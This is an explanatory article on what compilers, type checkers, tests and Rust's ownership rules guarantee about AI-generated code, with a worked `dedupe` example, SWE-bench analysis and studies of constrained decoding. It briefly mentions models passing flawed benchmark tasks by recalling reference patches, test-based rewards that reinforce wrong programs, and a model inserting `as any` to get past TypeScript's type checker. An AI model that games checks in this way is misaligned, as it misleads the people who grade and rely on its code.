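# What compilers, type checkers and test runs show about generated code

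## Correct programs and the checks that stand in for correctness

A program is functionally correct when it does what its specification requires on every permitted input. The specification states, in ordinary language or formal notation, what the program should do. No mechanical method can establish this correctness for every program, so programmers rely on narrower checks that a computer can do quickly. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and stops with an error if it cannot. A type checker looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to a list. Some languages also have rules that prevent a program from accessing memory it should not use. A test run executes the program on a few chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

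These checks matter a lot now that AI models write so much code. Researchers score models by the share of their programs that pass, and AI companies train models by rewarding passes. Each check establishes something definite about a program, but a program can pass and still be wrong.

### Specifications and correctness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* defines a functionally correct system as one that does what its specification requires. For a program p that takes an input and returns an output, let D be the set of permitted inputs, and let S(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for the input x. Then p is correct if, for every x in D, p eventually stops and S(x, p(x)) holds. Computer scientists call this total correctness. Partial correctness requires only that any answer the program returns be right, even if it never stops on some inputs.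 A program that loops forever on every input is therefore partially correct under any specification.

A specification differs from the intention behind it. *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that filters out calls from call centres. The customer wants to be rid of annoying calls, while the specification might require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, and block any incoming call from a number on the list. An app could meet this specification and still let through a call centre that changed its number yesterday. The philosopher Raymond Turner, whom the entry quotes, holds that something is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", meaning that if the program and the specification disagree, the program has to change. Turner grants that this is an idealisation, since people also revise specifications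 that turn out not to capture what the client wanted. The computer scientist Patrick Cousot (2001) listed as a practical limit of formal methods that no formal specification perfectly reflects what people informally expect. Even a flawless check against a specification would therefore not show that the specification was the right one.

### A small example

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a Python function `dedupe(xs)` that takes a list of integers and returns its distinct elements in order of first appearance. The model produces this candidate:

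```python
def dedupe(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The programmer has three tests:

```python
assert dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
assert dedupe([3]) == [3]
assert dedupe([]) == []
```

The candidate passes all three tests but is wrong. The call to `set` discards the duplicates and the original order, and `sorted` then puts the remaining elements in ascending order. On `[2, 1, 2]` the specification requires `[2, 1]`, but the candidate returns `[1, 2]`. It gives the right answer only when the distinct elements first appear in ascending order, as they do in each of the three tests. It correctly handles only one of the six orderings of three different numbers, and one of the 120 orderings of five.

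A correct version walks through the list and keeps each element it has not met before:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Whether the program is correct depends on the specification. If the programmer had asked only for a list of the distinct elements, in any order, `sorted(set(xs))` would have been correct. The three tests don't distinguish this looser request from the stricter one.

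These tests pass a wrong program, which is a false acceptance. A check can also fail a correct program, which is a false rejection. A grader that compared a program's text with a stored solution would reject the loop above if the stored solution used different variable names. Real correct code does vary in its text. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches (changes to existing code) that reviewers had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in syntax from the developers' own fixes.

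Many papers speak of false positives and false negatives instead, but these terms can have opposite meanings, depending on whether the author thinks of the check as looking for good programs or for faults. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of training rewards for coding models, a false positive is an incorrect solution that passes the tests. In Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation*, a guide to the mathematical theory behind many program-analysis tools, a false positive is a false alarm, where the tool reports a possible error in a program that has none.

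### Why no program can decide correctness

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can read any other program, compare it with a specification, and always return the right verdict. His theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack: no procedure can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property. The theorem applies to programs in any general-purpose language, including Python. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `if`, which a simple search can answer.

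The proof works by showing that a perfect correctness checker would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose someone had a function `is_correct_dedupe` that always finished and was never mistaken. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write down the following new program:

```python
def t(xs):
    a(i)                      # run a on i, ignore the result
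    return correct_dedupe(xs)
```

If `a` stops on `i`, `t` goes on to remove duplicates properly from any list it receives, so `t` is a correct `dedupe`. If `a` runs forever on `i`, `t` never returns, so `t` is not correct. We could therefore find out whether `a` stops on `i` by passing the text of `t` to `is_correct_dedupe`, without running either program.

Alan Turing had already shown that this is impossible. If a function `halts(p, x)` could always tell whether program `p` stops on input `x`, one could write a program `d` that takes a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes but stops if the answer is no. Running `d` on its own text produces a contradiction, because `d` would stop if and only if it did not stop. So `halts` cannot exist, and neither can `is_correct_dedupe`.

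Rice's theorem rules out any single automatic procedure that judges the correctness of every program without error. People can still settle particular cases, and one counterexample is enough to show that `sorted(set(xs))` is not a correct `dedupe`. The theorem applies even when the specification of `dedupe` is complete, so it does not depend on vagueness in what people want. The Qwen Team cites it to support the view that a perfect verifier for coding agents is not a realistic target, but the team's main reason is that people leave much of their intent unstated and often notice an omission only when a counterexample exposes it. A better theory of computation would not remove that difficulty.

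### What a check can do instead

Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, write that a perfect program analyser would be sound (miss no errors), be complete (raise no false alarms) and always finish. Rice's theorem means that no automatic tool can do all three for any interesting property of program behaviour. As Cousot puts it, every such tool must run forever, miss errors or raise false alarms on some programs. In practice, designers choose which of these failures to accept.

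One option is to check a weaker property. A type checker can confirm that `dedupe` takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers, but this is true of the correct version, the faulty candidate and a function that always returns the empty list. Checking a weaker property does not by itself avoid Rice's theorem. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a program that sets a variable to 17, runs some other computation, and changes the variable to 18 if that computation ever stops. Deciding whether the variable stays constant requires solving the halting problem. Practical checkers avoid this problem by applying strict rules to the program's text, chosen so that every program that follows them has the property. As a result, they reject some programs that would have behaved correctly.

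Testing instead runs the program on some inputs and checks the results. A test always finishes if each run has a time limit. But `dedupe` has to be right on lists of every length, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ lists of just two 64-bit integers. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this remark with Karl Popper's idea that experiments can refute a theory but never conclusively confirm it. A test also needs a test oracle, a source of the right output for each input. In the three tests above, the oracle is the value the programmer wrote on the right-hand side. It can also be another program or a person's judgement, as Wu and colleagues note. If the oracle is wrong, running more tests does not correct it.

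A checker can also require a proof along with the program. Finding a proof of correctness may take ingenuity, but checking that each step follows from earlier ones is routine and always finishes. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker may reject a correct program submitted without a proof. For the loop version of `dedupe`, the main step would be to show that after each pass `out` holds exactly the distinct elements read so far, in order of first appearance. No sound proof could exist for `sorted(set(xs))` if the formal specification includes the order requirement.

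### Checks as training rewards

AI companies use test results to train models as well as to grade them. The method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output that has earned a reward. The model writes several programs for the same task, a computer runs each one against the tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make programs like the ones that passed more probable. In a teaching example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a short script puts the candidate and the tests in a temporary folder, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of its group, as *Ockhamareto* (2026) explains, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. An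 execution-based reward is appealing because it comes from running the code and needs no second model trained to imitate human judgement. Its weakness is that an incorrect program can pass the tests. In the small example, `sorted(set(xs))` would earn a reward of 1, the same as the correct loop. The Qwen Team points out that false acceptances reinforce incorrect behaviour and false rejections penalise correct behaviour.

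### SWE-bench

Much of the research on generated code uses *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of tasks drawn from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, in one of 12 widely used Python projects. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

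The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. It has to produce a patch without access to the tests that decide its score or to the reference patch, the fix that the developers accepted, which changes about 33 lines on average. To score an attempt, the benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they relate to the issue itself. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, and they check for damage to the rest of the project. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51. The patch counts as having resolved the issue only if every test passes.

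Wu and colleagues call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it meets the requirement in every situation where the software has to work. A SWE-bench score is therefore a count of plausible patches, some of which are wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) equates passing the fail-to-pass tests with solving the issue, which is a stronger claim than the procedure can support.

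The same OpenAI document describes an example of the opposite error, in which a test rejects a valid solution. An issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires the function to issue a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion that the model never sees. A model that made the setting work as described would fail the test. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, the version that most later studies use.

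Scores have since risen close to the maximum. The best model in the original paper resolved 1.96% of the full set in 2023. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% of the Verified set. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 Verified tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had tests or descriptions so flawed that the tasks were extremely difficult or impossible. A score of 97% leaves only 15 tasks unsolved, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of those 82. It may have guessed the unstated details well, or it may have seen them in training. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because every leading model that OpenAI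 probed could reproduce the reference patch or details of the task text for at least some tasks.

Training tasks are often built the same way. The Qwen Team splits an accepted pull request into a fix and its tests, restores the project to its earlier state, and requires the tests to fail without the fix and pass with it. The team notes that this does not guarantee that the tests match the written instructions.

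## What compilers and type checkers guarantee

A compiler usually processes a generated program before any tests run. It works in steps, and each step can reject the program for a different kind of fault.

### What each step can reject

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A model is writing a function that should decide whether a piece of text represents a whole number, and it has got this far:

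```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The second line converts the text to a number called `num`. The third line stops at the start of a call to `parseInt`, a built-in function that reads a whole number from text. What the model writes next determines which compilation step, if any, will reject the program.

The parser runs first and groups the characters into expressions and statements according to the language's grammar. If the model writes a semicolon next, the bracket after `parseInt` never closes, and the parser stops with a syntax error.

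The next step, name resolution, connects each name in the program to its declaration. If the model adds the letters `ber`, the code is grammatical but refers to a variable, `number`, that doesn't exist.

The type checker then checks how the program uses each value. It rejects `num()` because a number can't be called as a function. It also rejects `parseInt(num, 10)`, the continuation that CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the study, generated without type constraints, because `parseInt` requires text and `num` is a number. It accepts `num.toString()`, which turns the number back into text. JavaScript would have made that conversion automatically, so `parseInt(num, 10)` would have worked at run time, and the type checker's rule about source code excludes a harmless program here.

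The last step is translation into machine code or another language. By then there are few reasons left to reject a program, but it can still exceed the compiler's capacity. For example, the C compiler CompCert rejects any function with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables, because no 32-bit machine could run it.

Across the models that Mündler and colleagues tested, 94% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript came from failed type checks and only 6% from syntax. The models had largely learned TypeScript's grammar but had more trouble with rules that depend on what the rest of the program declares.

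Compiling successfully guarantees much less in Python. The standard Python interpreter checks a program's syntax before running it, but checks names and types only when the program reaches them. If the faulty `dedupe` from the previous section called `sortd` instead of `sorted`, Python would still load the function and would raise an error only when someone called it. Programmers who want earlier warnings run a separate type checker, such as mypy.

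### From source code to machine code

A compiler should faithfully translate any program it accepts. The strongest evidence that it does is a mathematical proof, and the best-known example is the proof of CompCert, which translates most of C into assembly code, a readable form of machine code. CompCert's *Context and motivations* states the central theorem that if the compiler turns a source program S into code C without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of C is one of the possible observable behaviours of S. Observable behaviour includes whether the program stops, whether it stops normally or on an error, and all its input and output, in order, but not its running time or memory use.

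Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives the version that he and his colleagues proved. Write S ⇓ B for "S runs with behaviour B", and let Wrong be the set of behaviours in which a program performs a meaningless operation, such as reading past the end of an array. For all S, C and B:

if Comp(S) = OK(C), and S ⇓ B, and B is not in Wrong, then C ⇓ B.

The first condition allows the compiler to fail to compile a program. Leroy notes that a useless compiler that rejected every program would still satisfy the theorem. Developers therefore have to test whether their compiler accepts the programs people want to write.

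The theorem relates source code to machine code and doesn't cover what the programmer wanted. If someone wrote the faulty `dedupe` in C, CompCert would produce machine code that sorts the list, as the source does. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, said in an interview with ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that the compiler's specification concerns the meaning of its source and target languages.

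The theorem is more useful when someone has separately proved that the source program meets a specification. The machine code then meets it too, because its behaviour is among those the proof covered. Without a verified compiler, a translation bug could make the machine code violate the specification despite the proof. CompCert's developers wanted to rule out such bugs in software such as aircraft controls, where people do prove properties of source code.

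The proof covers the steps from the syntax tree, which the parser and type checker produce, to assembly code. It leaves out parsing, type checking, assembling and linking. The developers estimate that it covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms.

### How undefined behaviour breaks the link

The condition that B is not in Wrong matters a great deal in C, because the C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, and a compiler may do anything with a program that performs one. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard. One is signed overflow, which happens when arithmetic on ordinary integers produces a result too large to store.

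A 32-bit signed integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, which C calls `INT_MAX`. On most processors, adding 1 to this value wraps around to the lowest possible value, −2,147,483,648, or `INT_MIN`. Now take this function:

```c
int next_is_larger(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

A C compiler can replace the comparison `(x+1)>x` with 1 (true), even though a programmer who knows how the processor works would expect 0 (false) when `x` is `INT_MAX`. The replacement is valid because the comparison is true whenever `x+1` does not overflow, and the C standard allows any answer when it does. Yang and colleagues report that versions of the Intel, GCC and LLVM compilers evaluated `(x+1)>x` to 1 and also evaluated `INT_MAX+1` to `INT_MIN`. The standard permits both results, although they contradict each other as arithmetic.

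A compiler can remove a check that a programmer wrote for protection. For example, it may delete `if (x + 1 < x)`, a test meant to catch overflow, because it assumes that signed overflow never happens and so the test can never succeed. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. A routine code cleanup introduced the expression `1<<32`, which is undefined on 32-bit integers, and the compiler then turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

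CompCert gives signed overflow a definite result, so the behaviour of `next_is_larger` is defined there. Following a null pointer or reading outside an array still counts as going wrong, and the theorem does not cover programs that do either. Undefined behaviour also limits what a successful test run can show about generated C code, because a program that contains it may pass every test when compiled without optimisation and fail the same tests when compiled with the usual optimisations.

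### Bugs in ordinary compilers

Most compilers have not been proved correct. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs designed to avoid undefined behaviour, to find out how often compilers mistranslate valid programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared their output. Each program had only one correct output, so any disagreement meant that at least one compiler had a bug.

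"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes how, over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid inputs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, a version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

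CompCert did much better. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development. In an earlier version, it had found six in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover, and the developers responded by extending the proof. Another bug came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which the proof relied on. The description left out a limit on the size of one field in an instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that the processor could not encode, although the assembler caught them.

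Even so, when generated code behaves wrongly, the mistake is more often in the code itself than in the compiler's translation of it. In a run of one million random programs from Csmith, the newest versions of GCC and LLVM each mistranslated fewer than one in 10,000, even though Csmith's programs combine features of C in unusual ways. CompCert's developers call compiler bugs negligible in everyday software compared with the bugs already in the source.

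### Type soundness

A type checker provides a different kind of guarantee. In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved for a small language that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", meaning that a program that passes the type checker never applies an operation to the wrong kind of value. For example, it never adds an integer to a truth value.

*A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994) introduced a way to prove such results that extends easily to larger languages. It treats a computation as a series of small rewriting steps. Robert Harper then simplified the argument into the two theorems that textbooks now teach, according to *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024). The notation e : T means "the expression e has type T", and e → e′ means "e becomes e′ in one step of execution".

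- **Progress:** if e : T, then either e is a finished value or there is some e′ such that e → e′.
- **Preservation:** if e : T and e → e′, then e′ : T.

PAPL's *Safety and Soundness*, a chapter of a programming textbook, works through the expression `5 + (2 * 3)`, which has the type Number. Progress guarantees that the expression can take a step, which gives `5 + 6`. Preservation guarantees that this is still a Number, so progress applies again, and the next step gives 11. Repeating the argument shows that a well-typed program never gets stuck, meaning that it never reaches an unfinished state from which the language defines no next step. The expression `true + 3` would be stuck, because the language has no rule for adding a number to a truth value, but the type checker rejects it before it runs.

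A program that loops forever satisfies both conditions of the theorem, because it always has a next step. Most languages also permit certain run-time errors, such as an array index out of bounds, and the theorem treats these as legitimate outcomes. PAPL points out that this exception is also useful, since soundness proves that no error outside the permitted list can occur. But the proof does not depend on the right answer to `5 + (2 * 3)`, and both theorems still hold if the programmer meant to write `5 * (2 + 3)` instead.

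Sound type checkers also reject some programs that would never get stuck. Milner gives the example of a function that applies another function to both members of a pair. Given list reversal, it could safely reverse a list of numbers and a list of words, but his type checker rejects this use because it requires both members to have the same type. Milner acknowledged the loss and said he was not sure how much of a burden it would be.

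Timany and colleagues call the progress-and-preservation theorem rather weak because it covers only programs that are well-typed from end to end. This limit affects everyday code. Many safe languages provide ways around their own rules, such as `Obj.magic` in OCaml or `unsafe` blocks in Rust, and the theorem doesn't cover programs that use them. Timany and colleagues propose defining a type by how its values behave when the program runs, which makes it possible to prove that a particular piece of unsafe code is harmless to the rest of the program.

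### What the type of dedupe can rule out

The correct loop and the faulty candidate from the previous section both match the Python type of `dedupe`, `list[int]` to `list[int]`. So does a function whose whole body is `return xs`, because the type doesn't specify how the returned list relates to the original.

A more general type can say more. In the language Haskell, `[a] -> [a]` is the type of a function that takes a list of elements of any type `a` and returns a list of the same type. The caller chooses what `a` is, so the function cannot know whether it has received numbers, words or something else. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed that a type like this implies a law about every function that has it. If r is such a function, then for any function f on the elements and any list xs,

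map f (r xs) = r (map f xs),

where map f applies f to each element of a list. In other words, it makes no difference whether one changes the elements before or after applying r. The function r has no operation it can perform on the elements themselves, so all it can do is rearrange, drop or repeat them according to their positions.

`dedupe` does not satisfy this law. If xs = [1, 2] and f turns every number into 0, removing duplicates and then applying f gives [0, 0], but applying f and then removing duplicates gives [0]. So `dedupe` cannot have the type `[a] -> [a]`, because it has to compare elements and that type gives it no way to do so.

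Haskell can supply that means with the type `Eq a => [a] -> [a]`, which requires the elements to have an equality test. The law then holds only when f keeps equal elements equal and different elements different. The correct `dedupe` obeys this weaker law, but sorting breaks it. For example, if f swaps 1 and 2, sorting [2, 1] and then applying f to each element gives [2, 1], while applying f first and then sorting gives [1, 2]. The results differ, so no function of this type can sort its input. A Haskell version of `sorted(set(xs))` with this type would fail to compile, because an equality test cannot determine which of two elements is larger.

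That is a gain, since all three tests in the previous section missed this error. But many wrong functions remain. One always returns the empty list. Another, which Wadler discusses under the name `nub`, removes only adjacent duplicates, so it turns [1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 1]. The table compares the two types with the three tests, which expect [1, 1, 2] to give [1, 2] and expect [3] and [] to stay the same.

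| Candidate | `list[int]` to `list[int]` | `Eq a => [a] -> [a]` | The three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct loop | accepted | accepted | pass |
| Sort the distinct elements | accepted | rejected | pass |
| Return the input unchanged | accepted | accepted | fail |
| Always return the empty list | accepted | accepted | fail |
| Remove adjacent duplicates only | accepted | accepted | pass |

Types and tests catch different mistakes, so using both is better than using either alone. But the last candidate passes everything and is still wrong on `[1, 2, 1]`. Wadler's law needs some adjustment for a language like Haskell, where functions can run forever, because a function that never returns can be given any type. More elaborate type systems can express the full specification of `dedupe`, but the programmer must then supply a proof along with the code.

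### Type systems with deliberate gaps

Language designers can choose to give up soundness. TypeScript's design goals exclude a sound type system in favor of a balance between correctness and productivity. TypeScript has to work with existing JavaScript code, much of which follows patterns that a sound checker would reject.

TypeScript's *Soundness* documents several of the gaps. The simplest is the type assertion, by which a programmer overrides the checker:

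```typescript
const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number;
```

The checker now treats `usersAge` as a number, but it is still the text "23". `usersAge + 1` therefore gives the text "231", because `+` joins text in JavaScript. The compiler removes the types and puts no checks in their place, so nothing stops this when the program runs.

TypeScript can also miss type errors in code that doesn't explicitly override the checker. In its looser settings, it accepts a keyboard event handler where the program may supply any kind of input event. If a mouse event arrives, the handler tries to read a key code that the event doesn't have. This leniency suits a common way of writing event handlers in JavaScript. A stricter setting reports the mismatch.

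These gaps can be avoided. In *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript*, Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues (2015) built a sound mode for the language. It applies stricter rules during compilation and adds runtime checks for whatever those rules cannot verify.

Python's type annotations are optional, and the standard Python interpreter does not enforce them. If a program calls the correct `dedupe` on the text "hello", Python runs it and returns `['h', 'e', 'l', 'o']`, regardless of the annotations. A separate type checker would report an error, but a programmer can silence it with the type `Any`, a `cast`, or the comment `# type: ignore`. PAPL still classes Python as a safe language, because Python checks each operation as it runs and raises an error for one such as adding a number to a list. A type error in Python therefore tends to appear only at run time, when a particular input reaches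 the faulty line.

A model can write code that overrides the type checker. For example, adding `as any` to a line of TypeScript may make a rejected program pass without changing what the program does. Anyone who uses a type checker to grade generated code therefore needs to know whether the code contains such overrides.

### Forcing a model to write well-typed code

Type errors account for most compilation failures, so a model that could not make them might write better programs. Mündler and colleagues tested this with constrained decoding. A language model writes code one token (a short piece of text) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In constrained decoding, a checker examines each token the model picks and determines whether any continuation could still produce a valid program. If none could, the software sets that token's probability to zero and picks again.

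An ordinary type checker works only on finished programs, so Mündler and colleagues built one that handles unfinished code in a subset of TypeScript. After `parseInt(num`, it searches for chains of operations that turn a number into text. It finds `.toString()` and blocks the comma that CodeLlama 34B would otherwise have written.

The evaluation used TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. When the models wrote programs from descriptions or translated them from another language, the constraints more than halved the number of compilation errors. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by only 3.5 to 5.5% in relative terms. A model that had passed 60% of the problems would then pass between 62.1% and 63.3%. The gain was much larger, 37% on average, when the task was to repair programs that did not compile.

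Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the comparison with the same constraint software and the same six models. They ran each configuration ten times and generated about 104,000 programs in all. The models passed more tests without the constraints, except for two models at the most random setting on HumanEval, where the difference was not statistically significant. The table gives their HumanEval results at a temperature of 0.1, the least random setting, as percentages of all generated programs.

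| Model | Compiled, unconstrained | Passed tests, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained | Passed tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 91.8 | 35.7 | 90.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 92.6 | 58.4 | 92.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 98.3 | 70.4 | 94.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 98.1 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3 | 74.8 | 95.6 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6 | 50.3 | 94.9 | 46.5 |

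Better compilation could improve the unconstrained results only a little, because many of the incorrect programs already compiled. Of the programs Qwen-2.5 32B wrote, 98.1% compiled and 82.3% passed the tests, which means at least 15.8% compiled but were wrong. Only 1.9% failed to compile, so even if all of those had passed, the pass rate would have been at most 84.2%. More than half of the smallest model's programs compiled but failed the tests.

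This explains a small gain, but the constraints caused a loss. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to the constraint checker accepting only part of TypeScript. It does not support imports, programmer-defined types, or forward references (uses of a function before its definition). The models had learned to write all of these. The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 programs that Gemma-2 2B had written without constraints and that TypeScript's own compiler accepted.

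One HumanEval problem asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to a given limit. Without constraints, the model wrote a loop that called `isPalindrome` and defined that function below it, which is valid TypeScript. With constraints, the checker blocked the name because no such function existed yet. The model had already written `is`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something unrelated. It then tried to put the missing logic in a helper function that nothing called, so the program was well-typed but wrong. In other cases, the same obstacle led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or reached the token limit. This happened in 3.5% of constrained attempts by Qwen-2.5 32B and in none of its unconstrained attempts.

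To test the explanation, the researchers turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a checker that accepts every document with valid syntax. Constraining Gemma-2 2B with this complete checker raised the share of its documents that exactly matched the reference answer from 31.3% to 48.1%. When the researchers then forbade a single optional feature, the space before an equals sign, the share fell to 28.6%. A newer and larger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, gained nothing from the complete checker because it already made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding the space cut its score from 62.5% to 1.9%.

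These experiments are good evidence that incomplete constraints do harm, but they do not fully explain why Mündler and colleagues measured an improvement with the same software and models. The replication is large enough that its result is unlikely to be due to chance. In both studies, removing compilation errors did little for the programs that compile but do the wrong thing.

### Rewarding a model for code that compiles

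A compilation check can also serve as a training reward, with 1 for a program that the checker accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. This reward takes little compute and needs no tests. A model can learn from it to close its brackets, declare its variables and pass arguments of the right type, but not to tell the correct `dedupe` from `return xs`, because both earn 1.

Biagiola and colleagues tried to adapt models to the constraint checker by training Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 32B with the GRPO algorithm, using the checker's verdict as the only reward. They trained on problems where fewer than 10% of a model's earlier programs had passed the checker, then tested both models on the full sets of problems.

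Without constraints on its output, Gemma-2 2B got better at writing programs that compile but worse at writing programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval, the share that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, while the share that passed fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. On MBPP, compilation rose from 87.1% to 95.1% and test passing fell from 50.4% to 48.5%. The researchers attribute the decline to the reward, which favoured well-typed programs whether or not they worked. Qwen-2.5 32B had less room to improve at writing code that compiles, and its pass rates rose or fell by less than a percentage point.

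The declines are small, and the study's significance tests compare constrained with unconstrained output, not the models before and after training. The checker was also stricter than the real compiler, so the training discouraged some valid TypeScript. The results are stronger evidence that a compile-only reward fails to improve correctness than that it regularly reduces it. The training did help when the constraints were switched on. Qwen-2.5 32B passed 77.6% of the HumanEval tests, up from 72.3%, mainly because it less often ran into features that the checker did not support.

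The reward also becomes less useful as a model improves, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts in the same group. This experiment used groups of eight. If a model's programs compile 98.1% of the time, as Qwen-2.5 32B's did on HumanEval, and the attempts at each problem are independent, all eight attempts will compile in at least 86% of groups. Those groups may contain both right and wrong programs, but the training algorithm can't tell them apart by their reward.

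## What memory safety guarantees

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. A C program can pass the type checker and still break this rule, because the type of a C pointer does not record how much memory it points to or whether that memory is still in use. Attackers often exploit programs that are not memory-safe. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, an overview of the Rust language, cites a 2019 Microsoft report that 70% of the security vulnerabilities the company fixed were memory safety violations.

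### Out of bounds, out of date, or out of step

Spatial safety means that a program stays within the bounds of whatever it is accessing. This C function does not:

```c
int a[3] = {10, 11, 12};

int get(int i) {
    return a[i];
}
```

The valid positions are 0, 1 and 2, so `get(3)` reads the memory just after the array. C does not check the index, so the call may return whatever number is stored there or crash.

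Temporal safety means that a program uses memory only while that memory still belongs to it:

```c
int *v = malloc(2 * sizeof(int));
v[1] = 11;
int *p = &v[1];
v = realloc(v, 3 * sizeof(int));
printf("%d\n", *p);
```

The call to `realloc` asks for a larger block. If there is no room to extend the old block, the system copies the numbers to a new block and frees the old one, but `p` still holds the old address. The last line is then a use after free. If the block happens to grow in place, the program will probably print 11, as its author expected. A test of this code can therefore pass on one machine and fail on another.

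A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory without coordinating, and at least one of them writes to it:

```c
int hits = 0;

void *count(void *arg) {
    hits = hits + 1;
    return NULL;
}
```

If two threads run `count` at the same time, both may read 0 and store 1, which loses a hit. Data races are undefined behaviour in C, so the effects can go beyond a wrong count. Java and Go avoid use after free by releasing memory only when the program can no longer reach it, but both languages permit data races.

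### Ownership and borrowing

Rust gives programmers about as much control over memory as C does, and its compiler rules out use after free and data races before the program runs. Every piece of memory has one owner, usually a variable. Passing a vector (a list that can grow) to a function moves ownership to that function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. The compiler also inserts code to free the memory when its owner goes out of scope.

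A function can also borrow a value without owning it. A shared reference, written `&T`, allows reading, and any number of them can exist at once. A mutable reference, written `&mut T`, allows writing, and while it is in use the program cannot reach the same value any other way. The compiler works out the lifetime of each reference, the stretch of code where the program may still use it.

Here is a Rust counterpart of the `realloc` example:

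```rust
let mut v = vec![10, 11];
let vptr = &mut v[1];
v.push(12);
println!("{}", *vptr);
```

The compiler rejects line 3 because it would borrow `v` as mutable a second time. The reference `vptr` borrows from `v` on line 2 and remains in use until line 4. The call to `push` on line 3 needs its own mutable reference because adding an element may move the whole vector. Without line 4, the lifetime of `vptr` would end before the call to `push`, and the compiler would accept the program.

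The same rule prevents data races. Two threads can read the same vector through shared references, but adding an element requires a mutable reference, so the program does not compile if either thread tries to add one. Threads that have to change shared data can use a `Mutex`, a lock that gives one thread at a time exclusive access.

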